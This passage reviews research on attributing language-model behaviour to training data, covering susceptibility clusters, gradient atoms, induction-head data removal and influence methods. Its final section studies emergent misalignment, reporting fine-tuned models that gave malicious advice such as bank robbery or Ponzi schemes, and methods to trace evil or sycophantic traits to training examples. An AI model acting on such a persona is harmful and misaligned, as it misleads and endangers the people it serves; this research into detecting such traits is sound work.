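They also tested whether the original 510 clusters hold together in the larger models. For each model, they linked the same tokens according to that model's susceptibilities and recalculated each cluster's conductance. The values stayed well below 1, whereas random sets of tokens had a conductance of about 1. This suggests that the larger models respond to the same patterns. But many clusters consist of a single token in similar contexts, so comparing them with random occurrences of that token would have been a more demanding test.

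The runs took a lot of compute for models of this size. Each used 16 to 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours for a model with 1.4 billion weights.

The sampling may be unreliable in larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) used the same kind of sampler on Pythia-1B to estimate a different quantity. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When the weights were pulled back strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the training loss no longer had any real effect on the samples, which were little more than Gaussian noise. In Pythia-14M, opening and closing quotation marks stopped forming separate clusters under Gaussian noise. If the samples from Pythia-1.4B had either problem, its clusters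 may not describe the trained model.

Ji and colleagues avoided this by varying one component at a time and keeping only changes that preserved the predictions. They also report that researchers have applied this family of methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion.

The reward model comes from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers train it on pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one. These models often learn to prefer long or heavily formatted replies. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 9B and calculated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the losses on a benchmark. The longer or more formatted reply is the worse one in the benchmark's hard questions and the better one in its easy questions. The researchers calculated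 new weights for the training pairs that should improve the model on the hard questions and make it worse on the easy ones, then retrained it with those weights.

Accuracy on the hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy ones fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The Pythia clusters have not had a retraining test like this one, which shows that susceptibilities can predict useful changes in a much larger model.

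It also allows a rough comparison with SteerRM, an activation method that uses SAE features to reduce the same bias without retraining. In its main published result, on a different reward model, SteerRM gained 10.3 percentage points on the hard questions and lost 5.5 on the easy ones. Wang and colleagues gained 10.2 and lost 5.6 when they set separate targets for each subject in the benchmark. The two methods can evidently reduce the same bias by similar amounts, but nobody has tested whether they do so by acting on the same concept.

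Reweighting with targets set by difficulty alone also made the model much worse at judging replies to safety-related questions that a chatbot should answer. From the new weights, Wang and colleagues identified a small class of training pairs as the main cause, and they confirmed this with an experiment that removed the effect of those pairs. They used benchmark losses as observables, not the responses of attention heads, and did not cluster the training pairs, so their results don't show whether a model of this size has clusters like those in Pythia-14M.

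## Decomposing training gradients into shared directions

Gordon and colleagues suggested applying dictionary learning to susceptibilities, so that a token could belong to several patterns. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applied dictionary learning to the gradients of training documents.

### Quanta

Michaud, Liu and colleagues had already grouped examples by gradient in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They proposed that language models learn many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they called quanta, and that each is either learned or not. They reasoned that if a model uses the same weights to predict two tokens, the gradients for those tokens should point in similar directions.

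They tried this on a Pythia model with 19 million weights, not counting those that turn tokens into vectors and back. They chose 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability above about 90%, leaving out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text. Tokens predicted this well have small gradients, so the researchers scaled all the gradients to the same length before sorting them into 400 clusters.

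Most of the clusters they inspected contained one token in similar contexts, but one contained different numbers that each continued a sequence. In a second model, trained on simple stories, one cluster contained quotation marks that open a line of speech.

Some of the grouping by token may be an artefact. Michaud and colleagues ignored the gradients of the input and output weights, partly because these may reflect the tokens more than the model's computation. But the error signal that reaches every other layer also depends on which token was correct, so two predictions of the same token can have similar gradients even if the model makes them for different reasons.

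The clustering also assumes that each prediction relies on a single quantum, an assumption the researchers call "likely unrealistic". *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that doesn't assume this. It looks for directions in the weights that can be combined, a few at a time, to approximate any example's gradient.

### From 5,000 documents to 500 atoms

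Rosser fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion weights, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The fine-tuning froze the original weights and trained a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it modifies. The adapter had 136 of these thin matrices, all in the attention layers, with 2.2 million weights in total.

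The method has five steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each document with respect to the adapter's weights.
2. For each thin matrix, keep the gradient's components along the top 50 directions from EK-FAC, and divide each component by the square root of its damped curvature. This leaves 6,800 numbers per document.
3. Scale these vectors to the same length and find 500 directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few atoms approximates each document's vector.
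4. For each atom, take the 20 documents that use it most and calculate the average cosine between their full gradients. This is the atom's coherence, which would be 1 if all 20 documents pushed the weights in exactly the same direction.
5. Convert the atom back into a change to the adapter's 2.2 million weights.

The square root in step 2 connects the method to influence functions, because taking the dot product of two documents' vectors combines their square roots into a division by the damped curvature. Before the scaling in step 3, this dot product is the damped influence of one document on the other, apart from the sign and the discarded directions. The atoms summarise these influences across the whole dataset, so nobody has to choose a query. However, step 2 keeps the directions with the most curvature, whereas influence functions give extra weight to the flattest ones.

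Step 3 has the same kind of objective as an SAE, but it solves for the coefficients directly instead of training an encoder to compute them. Its dictionary is also much smaller, with 500 directions in a space of 6,800 dimensions, whereas the SAEs in Gordon and colleagues' comparison had far more directions than dimensions. A behaviour that appears in only a few of the 5,000 documents is unlikely to get its own direction.

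The results depend on the penalty for using many atoms. At the chosen setting, the median atom was active in about 100 documents. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the median atom was active in about half the dataset. With a penalty ten times as strong, no document used any atom. Once the EK-FAC factors were available, the whole procedure took less than half an hour.

Of the 500 atoms, 43 had a coherence above 0.1, and five of these were above 0.5:

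- short factual questions (0.725)
- grammar and sentence editing (0.672)
- yes/no and true/false questions (0.647)
- simple arithmetic (0.643)
- sorting items into several categories (0.614).

Rosser regards most of the other 457 atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures. The descriptions come from reading each atom's top 20 documents. Even a fairly coherent atom may not match a single concept. The ninth most coherent, for example, combines code, translation and operations on sets. Some concepts are also spread over several atoms, with three for grammar correction and five for code.

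### Task type or topic

Rosser found that the atoms separate documents by task, such as arithmetic, editing or classification, rather than by topic, such as science, history or culture. One atom, for facts about science and maths, is a partial exception. The finding fits Ruis and colleagues' evidence that models learn general procedures from their training data, but the pattern could come from the fine-tuning data or the method.

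The data mixed distinct tasks, which made task types easy to find. Rosser acknowledges that more naturalistic text might give different atoms, and when Michaud and colleagues clustered gradients from ordinary text, they mostly found patterns involving single tokens. The adapter changed only attention, so the gradients also leave out anything the model would have learned in its other layers.

Other studies that cluster gradients have also found groups that look like tasks. In *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers sorted coding instructions into four clusters and judged that 82% of 400 samples matched their cluster's main type of task. But the types included database code and mathematical reasoning, which are topics as much as tasks. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) found little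 correlation between how similar two examples' gradients are and how similar their meanings are.

Gradients can also reflect which model wrote an answer. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) clustered the gradients of solutions written by several AI models and almost perfectly recovered which model wrote each one.

*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) separates task from format by varying them independently. The researchers took five sets of questions, including trivia, school maths and predicting the output of code, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats. Two formats required a true/false or yes/no judgement, four were styles of multiple choice, and one was JSON, a format for structured data. They then measured the average cosine between the gradients of each pair of datasets,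 adjusting for how much the gradients varied within each dataset.

The cosine was about 0.4 between different sets of questions with the same kind of answer, and about zero between the same questions with different kinds of answer. This pattern held in eight models from four families, and from the earliest pretraining checkpoints tested to the end of fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model or data mixture.

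The formula (h₁ · h₂)(s₁ · s₂) for the dot product of two tokens' gradients suggests why. Two versions of a maths question may produce similar activations, which makes the first factor large. But if one answer is "True" and the other is "B", the changes needed to the model's output are unrelated, so the second factor and the product are both close to zero. A method that uses only activations could still detect that both questions are about maths.

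Some of Rosser's task types may therefore be answer formats. Of the five most coherent atoms, four involve short answers of a fixed kind: a word or number, yes or no, the result of a sum, or a category. Format can't explain everything, because arithmetic and factual questions have separate atoms even though both can have numeric answers. Task and format also overlap, since judging whether a proposed answer is true is a different task from working one out. Kim and colleagues did not correct their gradients for curvature. Running Rosser's method on their 35 datasets would show whether its atoms correspond to the type of question or the format of the answer.

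### Steering with an atom

Rosser tested five atoms by adding each one to the adapter's weights, or subtracting it, at five strengths. For each atom, the model answered 100 questions, about 60 of which invited the behaviour. A simple text search then counted how often the behaviour appeared. The search for bulleted lists, for example, looked for at least two lines starting with a bullet, dash or asterisk. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across all strengths and both directions.

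| Behaviour | Coherence | Without steering | Highest | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| "Refusal" | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The "refusal" atom concerns replies such as "Please provide the input", not refusals of harmful requests. The model replies this way when, for instance, someone asks it to correct a sentence but doesn't include one. Steering in one direction made the model reply "Okay." instead, and steering in the other made its answers longer, so Rosser suggests that the atom may partly capture how terse the model is.

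The rise in bulleted lists is the most convincing result, because a random change to the weights is unlikely to produce so many. The falls are weaker evidence, because a change that damages the model enough will reduce any of these behaviours to zero, and Rosser reports that the model became incoherent under strong steering with the yes/no atom. A comparison with random directions of the same size would help to rule this out, but the paper doesn't include one. Rosser also writes that all five behaviours fell to near zero, although code fell only to 28%. With 100 questions per test, the small increases for numbered lists and "refusal" could easily be due to chance.

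The atom with the largest increase had one of the lowest coherence scores, so discarding the less coherent atoms could remove directions that strongly affect behaviour.

Steering can distinguish between concepts that fit the same documents. If an atom's top documents all give advice in bulleted lists, the concept could be "advice" or "bulleted lists", and moving the weights along the atom should change the model differently in each case. Steering also tests the direction the documents share without the other things the model would learn from training on each document.

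However, steering doesn't show that the model learned the behaviour from those documents. Like the tail-patch score, the atoms describe how further training on the documents would change the finished model. Gemma had also been through instruction tuning before Rosser's fine-tuning, and could have learned to write lists then. Only retraining the model without the atom's documents and testing it again could show whether the behaviour came from them.

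### Comparing atoms with activation features

Rosser did not run an SAE on the same model and documents, so the idea that atoms capture tasks where SAE features would capture topics is an inference, though the formula makes it plausible. A comparison on closely related models should be possible because SAEs are publicly available for the base version of Gemma-3 4B.

The closest work so far is *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026), which covers 15 tasks and ten models, including the base version of Gemma-3 4B. Drechsel and Herbold chose each concept in advance and used pairs of words that differ in it, such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence. They built directions from each set of pairs using the model's activations, the gradients with respect to those activations, or the gradients with respect to the weights. They also picked the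 SAE feature that best distinguished the words.

They then measured how well each direction detected the concept, and how much steering with it could change the probability of the target word without making the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Directions from activations were best at detection, and directions from gradients were best at steering. SAE features had the smallest steering effects on average.

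For gender in Gemma-2 2B, the difference in average activations detected the concept perfectly but changed the probability by only 2.2 percentage points. The difference in average weight gradients detected it almost as well and changed the probability by 43.9 points, while the SAE feature changed it by 28 points. This gap between the activation and gradient directions is one of the larger ones, and in Mistral-7B the activation direction steered gender better.

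Part of the gap arises because the activations differ only once the model has read "he" or "she", but steering has to work before that word appears. Choosing SAE features from the preceding position raised their average effect from 5 to 7.5 points, still far below that of the gradient methods.

A gradient measures how changes to the model affect its output, so directions built from gradients should be good at changing behaviour. Strong steering is therefore not enough to show that an atom describes a concept better than an SAE feature does. Because Drechsel and Herbold named their concepts beforehand, their experiment also can't show whether the two approaches would discover the same concepts without labels.

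*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) represents each training example both by its SAE activations and by its gradients projected onto the SAE's directions, so both descriptions refer to the same set of features. A researcher could use this technique to check directly whether the features active in a document are also the ones that training on it would change. So far, the technique has been used to select and order training data.

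## Tracing a known concept or circuit back to its training data

After tracing a probe's direction or an attention head back to its training data, researchers can remove that data, retrain the network and check whether the same direction or head forms again. Two groups have done this, and their results seem to conflict. Removing 10,000 images from an image classifier's training data did not measurably change how well a probe could detect snakes, but removing about a tenth of the text from one stage of a language model's training delayed the formation of the attention heads that perform induction.

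### Snakes and textures in an image classifier

Konz and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on a tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 photographs. Besides their snake probe, they trained one for "high-low frequencies", places where fine detail meets a smooth region, such as fur against a plain background. No dataset labels this pattern, but earlier researchers had identified neurons in Inception-v1 that respond to it, so Konz and colleagues trained the probe using the images that activated those neurons most strongly.

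They trained 20 copies of the network from different random seeds, fitted a probe to each copy at several layers, and used TRAK to score every training image by its influence on the probes' predictions. In an early layer, the highest-scoring images for snakes had snake-like textures, while in deeper layers they showed whole snakes. This fits the usual view that early layers detect textures and later ones detect objects, although the published evidence is at most ten top images per layer.

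Different types of probe for the same concept, at the same layer, can also lead to different training data. When the researchers forced the snake probe to use only a few of the numbers in each activation, almost all of the highest- and lowest-ranked images had a honeycomb texture that resembled scales.

The researchers then removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images for each concept, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. The probes' accuracy did not change for either concept, including for probes that used only a few numbers. Konz and colleagues concluded that the evidence for a concept is diffuse, meaning that a network learns it from many examples rather than a special few.

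### What the unchanged accuracy could mean

The influence scores somewhat support this conclusion, because they were similar for most examples of a concept. If thousands of snake photographs are nearly interchangeable, a network trained without many of them can learn the same thing from the rest.

But the scores may have been poor. TRAK needs a gradient for each training image, and the researchers computed it from the loss for classifying images as snake or not snake. The network had learned from a different loss, for sorting images into 1,000 classes. The scores therefore estimate how each image would have affected a snake detector, which may differ from how it affected the classifier. The researchers also averaged the scores over a validation set of about 5,000 images, only about 85 of which came from the snake classes, so an image could rank highly by helping the probe rule out snakes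 in pictures of other things.

Konz and colleagues do not report how many of the 10,000 removed images were of snakes. The training set had only 2,187 snake images, so an ideal ranking could have removed all of them, leaving a network trained on no snake images.

The probe may also have been able to identify snakes even if the retrained network had no concept of them. The researchers removed images from the network's training data but not from the probe's, so each new probe still learned from all 2,187 snake photographs. The network's activations would still carry information about scales, curves and undergrowth, which the probe could learn to combine. High accuracy would then show only that snakes are decodable from general visual features, not that the network treats snakes as one thing. The researchers could have tested this by fitting the same probe to a network trained without any snakes.

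High-low frequencies are an even easier target, since most photographs contain some edge between a detailed region and a smooth one. The researchers worried that their probe might only detect edges, so they trained another to tell high-low frequencies from ordinary boundaries. It was right about 75% to 90% of the time, so the activations do distinguish the two patterns, but the original probe may not have used the distinction.

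The high-low frequency result also relies on a validation set of 20 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of 5 percentage points. Within each network, the probes had the same accuracy no matter how many images the researchers removed. The snake probe's validation set had 170 images, which is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. For the snakes, the probe is the most serious problem, because its accuracy could have stayed high whether or not the network had lost the concept.

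### Influence on an attention head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studied induction heads and previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Induction heads continue a sequence from earlier in the text, and previous-token heads attend to the token before the current one. Neither target requires a probe trained on labelled data.

The influence function scores each training sample by its estimated effect on a new observable, f, which measures how well the head performs its task. The gradients and the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian cover only the head's weights. A positive score predicts that giving the sample more weight would strengthen the head.

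For an induction head, the researchers built sequences of random tokens and repeated each sequence. At each repeated token, they measured how much the head's output directly raised the model's score for the token that had followed it the first time. They added up these amounts to get f. Because the tokens are random, the head can't do well by remembering familiar phrases. For a previous-token head, f is the average share of attention that goes to the preceding token.

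Restricting the calculation to one head means it needs much less compute. Scoring about a million samples took 11.6 GPU-hours for the smallest model, and the researchers also ran the method on OLMo-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, in 384 GPU-hours. However, the restriction leaves out indirect effects. An induction head can depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but the method would not count text that helped only by improving that earlier head.

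The samples that ranked highest for induction heads were full of repetition. They included XML files with repeated tags, LaTeX, computer code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". A developer cleaning a training set might throw much of this away. In OLMo-2-7B, the repetition was often looser, as in a list of search phrases that all followed one template.

### Removing and adding the data

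Induction heads form during a fairly short period, when their scores rise sharply. Chen and colleagues scored every sample that the models saw in this period, which ran from step 1,000 to step 1,999 in the 14-million-parameter model. They then retrained the models with the same settings, random seed and data order, but ignored the gradients of the roughly 100,000 highest-scoring samples, about a tenth of the total. In other runs, they inserted a second copy of each of these samples instead.

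Removing the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect. This pattern held for both kinds of head at all four model sizes. For the previous-token head in the largest model, the researchers removed only 10,000 of 716,800 samples, or 1.4%.

A random control doesn't rule out that any repetitive text would work as well. The researchers built a stricter control that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the top samples and also accounted for the type of text and its predictability. The samples chosen by influence score still had a larger effect, so the scores seem to capture more than repetition.

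A language model extracted templates from the top 2,000 samples for the 14-million-weight model and wrote programs to generate new text from those templates. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the window in every model.

| Weights in the model | Normal training | With synthetic text | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | +11% |
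| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | +16% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | +10% |

In the largest model, templates drawn from its own top samples raised the score by only 2.6%. Such a small gain would be surprising if each ranking identified the text most useful for training its own model. It suggests that the benefit comes from a general kind of text, and that the exact ranking for a particular head matters less.

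Other evidence suggests that the data supports induction in general. In the 14-million-weight model, the top samples for one induction head had about ten times as much influence on other induction heads as on most heads that do something else, and removing or duplicating those samples changed the other induction heads. In the 160-million-weight model, some heads weakened after an intervention while others grew stronger, so a single head's score can exaggerate how much the whole model changed. The researchers also measured how much better each model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. This ability rose and fell with the induction heads, although repetitive text could have improved it in other ways.

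### Concentrated influence, diffuse origins

The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence on induction heads. But the heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen and colleagues removed those samples or duplicated them. Induction continued to develop even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in the window.

No particular batch of data triggered the sudden rise either. High-scoring samples appeared at a steady rate throughout the window. When the researchers replaced the top samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top samples from earlier or later in training, the heads formed much as before, but random replacements made a clear difference.

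The researchers infer that evidence for induction builds up steadily until the heads form, and that repetitive samples supply more of it per token. If so, a small part of the data can greatly affect when a head appears, even though almost any large sample of text would eventually produce one.

### Other internal targets

An attention head is a convenient target because researchers already know what it does. For behaviours with no known circuit, they have to choose another target, such as an SAE feature or the direction of a personality trait. Chen and colleagues applied their method to two SAE features and found that the top samples for one were full of LaTeX, but they did not retrain a model to check the results.

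In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) estimated how individual fine-tuning examples would change a linear regression that predicts a language model's refusals. The regression uses 75 SAE features from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to predict how likely the model is to begin its reply to a prompt with "I can't". Each feature's coefficient shows whether it goes with refusing or complying. To score a fine-tuning example, they trained the language model on it for one step, measured the changes in the features and in the probability of "I can't", and calculated how the coefficients would shift.

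This can reveal side effects of training. Training the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as intended. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature that responds to requests about religious and ethnic groups. But the regression approximates the model poorly. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing "comply".

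The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful replies to harmless ones. They compared this set with two smaller ones.

| Training set | Refusals | Helpful replies | Accuracy on 200 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 85.0% |
| All examples | 100 | 100 | 79.5% |
| 86 examples removed by score | 53 | 61 | 80.0% |
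| 34 examples removed after human review | 66 | 100 | 84.0% |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points in the last row amounts to nine prompts. It came from refusing fewer harmless requests, 28 out of 100 instead of 38. Removing any third of the refusals from the training data, and none of the helpful replies, could have this effect. When the researchers removed examples of both kinds, accuracy barely changed. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they need a comparison with random removal and that they used only one random seed.

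In *Correcting Influence*, Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) used SAE features to link training data to a model's answers. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions and inserted an SAE at a middle layer. They still measured each training example's influence on the loss on a test question, but they divided that influence among the features active in the example. A feature's share is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the example's influence changes as that activation rises. One backward pass gives the shares for all the features, which makes the calculation practical.

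For a question about why Orion seems to move across the sky, the top training example was one about when the Earth's rotation makes the stars appear to move. The features with the most influence were active on phrases such as "Earth rotating". The researchers see this as a shared idea, but the two questions also share several words, so a keyword search might have found the same example.

To test the features, Yu and colleagues switched off the ones with the most influence while the model answered. Removing 50 to 100 of them often changed the answer, and did more damage than removing the most active features, the most frequent ones or a random set. This is good evidence that the model uses those features, but not that it learned the answer from the training examples linked to them. They did not retrain a model without those examples. They also didn't compare their ranking with one based on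 each feature's direct effect on the answer, which would need no training data.

### Why removal mattered in one experiment and not the other

Only the experiments on image concepts and attention heads removed the top-ranked pretraining data and trained again. They differ in at least four ways.

| | Image concepts | Attention heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the researchers traced | Predictions of a probe fitted afterwards | The working of one head |
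| Most data removed | About 8% of the training set | About 10% of the samples in the window |
| When the data was missing | Throughout training | While the head was forming |
| What they measured | Probe accuracy after training | The head's score during training |

The fraction of data was similar in both, so it can't explain the difference. In general, both the fraction and the size of the pieces matter. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small language model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Penalising about 2% of the tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The penalty is a stronger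 intervention than deletion, but the researchers also found that the document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text.

The kind of unit probably matters more. A head's score depends on what the network has learned, so it falls if the head hasn't formed. The snake probe is trained on a fresh set of labelled snake examples each time the network is retrained, so it can make up for much of what the network has lost.

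However, the choice of target doesn't guarantee that removing training examples will have the intended effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They intervened on 2.5% of the data in four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight in training had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers to decline made the models decline more often, and rewriting random examples had a much smaller effect.

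The ranking had therefore found examples with some special effect on the model, even though deleting them did little. One likely reason is that the model can still learn the same thing from other examples after a deletion, whereas rewriting adds examples that contradict it. Luo and colleagues point out that influence functions predict the effect of small changes in an example's weight, so the success of rewriting doesn't show that those predictions were right.

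Matlin and colleagues argue that the same data can be important at one stage of training and redundant at another. Chen and colleagues removed samples just as the heads were forming, when a shortage would have the most visible effect, but the models could learn from new repetitive text after that window. Konz and colleagues ran a more severe test by removing images for the whole of training, but the network still had plenty of time to catch up over 176 passes through the remaining images.

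The two studies may differ most in when the researchers measured the outcome. Konz and colleagues looked only at finished networks, so they would have missed any delay in learning about snakes. Chen and colleagues followed the heads throughout the window and saw the delay, but the heads ended up with similar scores. If they had measured only the final scores, they too might have concluded that removing the most influential data made no difference.

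## Finding the fine-tuning data behind a harmful trait

Retraining tests are much easier to run on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data, because researchers can fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights on a few thousand examples many times. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to compare two influence methods with two activation methods. Each method ranked the same training examples by how much they seemed to teach a harmful trait. The researchers then removed the examples at the top or bottom of each ranking, retrained the model and measured the trait again.

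### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

The harmful traits came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from incorrect advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

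Their results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens concepts the model already has. They compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The model answers questions, first with instructions to show the trait and then with instructions to do the opposite. The persona vector is the average activation on the first set of answers minus the average on the second. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a researcher only has to supply a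 written description of the trait.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also used persona vectors to look for training data that would cause a trait. They measured how far the activations on each example lie along the vector. Kowal and colleagues explain how this method relates to influence functions.

### From influence to projection

The four methods give these scores to a training example z, which consists of a prompt x and an answer y.

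| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Influence function | g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z |
| Concept Influence | −∇f_vᵀ H⁻¹ g_z |
| Projection difference | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] |
| Vector filter | v · a(x, y) |

Here v is the persona vector, a(x, y) is the activation at a chosen layer when the model processes x and y, and y′ is the answer the model gives to x before fine-tuning. The first two methods use the fine-tuned model's most harmful answers as queries. For the influence function, g_q is the gradient of the loss on such an answer. For Concept Influence, the observable is f_v, the activation along v on that answer.

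In this table, a positive score always means that the example teaches the trait. The influence function has no minus sign because its observable is the log-probability of the harmful answer, as in Grosse and colleagues' work. Kowal and colleagues include the minus sign in their formula for influence functions but omit it from their formula for Concept Influence. Read literally, the second formula would rank the examples that reduce the trait highest. The omission is presumably a notation error, since removing their top-ranked examples did reduce the trait.

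The other three methods follow from the influence function in six steps.

1. Replace the log-probability of the harmful answer with f_v. This gives Concept Influence. It is a choice of observable, so it involves no approximation.
2. Rewrite the gradients using the chain rule. Let J_q describe how the activation on the query changes with each weight, and let J_z do the same for the training example. Then ∇f_v = J_qᵀv and g_z = J_zᵀ∇ₐL, where ∇ₐL is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. This is exact for weights up to the chosen layer. Later weights can't affect f_v, so they drop out in the next step.
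3. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix. This leaves −vᵀM∇ₐL, where M = J_qJ_zᵀ. The assumption is that the loss curves equally in every direction.
4. Replace M with the identity matrix too, which leaves −v · ∇ₐL. This assumes that any push the training example gives to its own activation carries over unchanged to the query.
5. Replace −∇ₐL with a(x, y) − a(x, y′). This gives projection difference, and it is another assumption.
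6. Leave out a(x, y′). This gives the vector filter, and assumes that the model's own answers all lie about equally far along v.

Kowal and colleagues call the two activation methods first-order approximations of Concept Influence. However, the derivation does not limit the errors from the last four steps, so only an experiment can show whether the ranking holds despite them.

Step 4 discards the most. For a single linear layer, M is the identity multiplied by h_q · h_z, where h_q and h_z are the activations entering the layer. This is the first factor in the formula (h₁ · h₂)(s₁ · s₂), so setting M to the identity treats every training example as equally similar to the query. In a deep network, M can also turn one direction into another. Training on wrong sums might push the activations towards evil on a question about revenge, even if the wrong sums have no component along the evil vector.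 After step 4, the query no longer appears in the formula, so the score can't capture this connection.

Step 5 has an intuitive justification. Training lowers the loss by moving the activation against its gradient, and the difference between the two answers also points roughly from the model's current behaviour toward the behaviour in the data. But the gradient is computed from one text and the difference from two, so they may point in different directions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) proposes a method that traces behaviour using both activations and their gradients, which keeps it closer to step 4.

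### Retraining on four datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets. In each dataset, half the answers were normal and half were harmful or wrong.

| Dataset | Example of a bad answer |
| --- | --- |
| Misaligned opinions | An invented secret plan by Germany to dominate Europe |
| Bad medical advice | Telling a diabetic to skip every third dose of insulin |
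| Insecure code | A database query that an attacker could exploit |
| Maths mistakes | Working out half of 48 as 48 × 2 = 96 |

They computed the influence scores with EK-FAC, using only the attention layers. After each retraining, a language model rated how evil or sycophantic the new model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

The highly ranked examples generally mattered. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model much more evil than training on everything. For the insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected part.

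For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The two activation methods beat the ordinary influence function on opinions and medical advice, which resemble the questions used to test for evil. They did worse on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the bad examples. Projection difference could work where the vector filter failed, but it was less reliable than the gradient methods.

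A likely reason is that a wrong sum doesn't sound evil, so its activations don't lie far along the evil vector. Projection difference can partly compensate by comparing the wrong solution with the model's own solution to the same problem, which cancels the problem's contribution. The gradient methods can also pick up indirect effects of training on the query, which step 4 removes.

The results for sycophancy are less favourable to Concept Influence. It still beat the influence function in Qwen, but projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway. In Llama, the influence function again did worse than the methods that use the persona vector, and the vector filter, which needs little compute, worked well. Insecure code did not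 misalign Llama, so that dataset is little help in judging which method is better there.

The activation methods also used the model from before fine-tuning, while the gradient methods used the fine-tuned model. Some of the differences in their results could therefore come from the choice of model rather than the method. Kowal and colleagues propose a more systematic comparison as future work.

### Which rankings agree

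Kowal and colleagues also correlated the methods' scores. The three methods that use the persona vector almost always agreed with one another more than the two activation methods agreed with the influence function. Except on the medical data, Concept Influence and the influence function agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45.

This is low for two methods that use the same training-example gradients and the same Hessian approximation. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from the same model fine-tuned with different random seeds. They used a different model and different data, but the gap suggests that changing the observable alters the ranking more than changing the random seed does.

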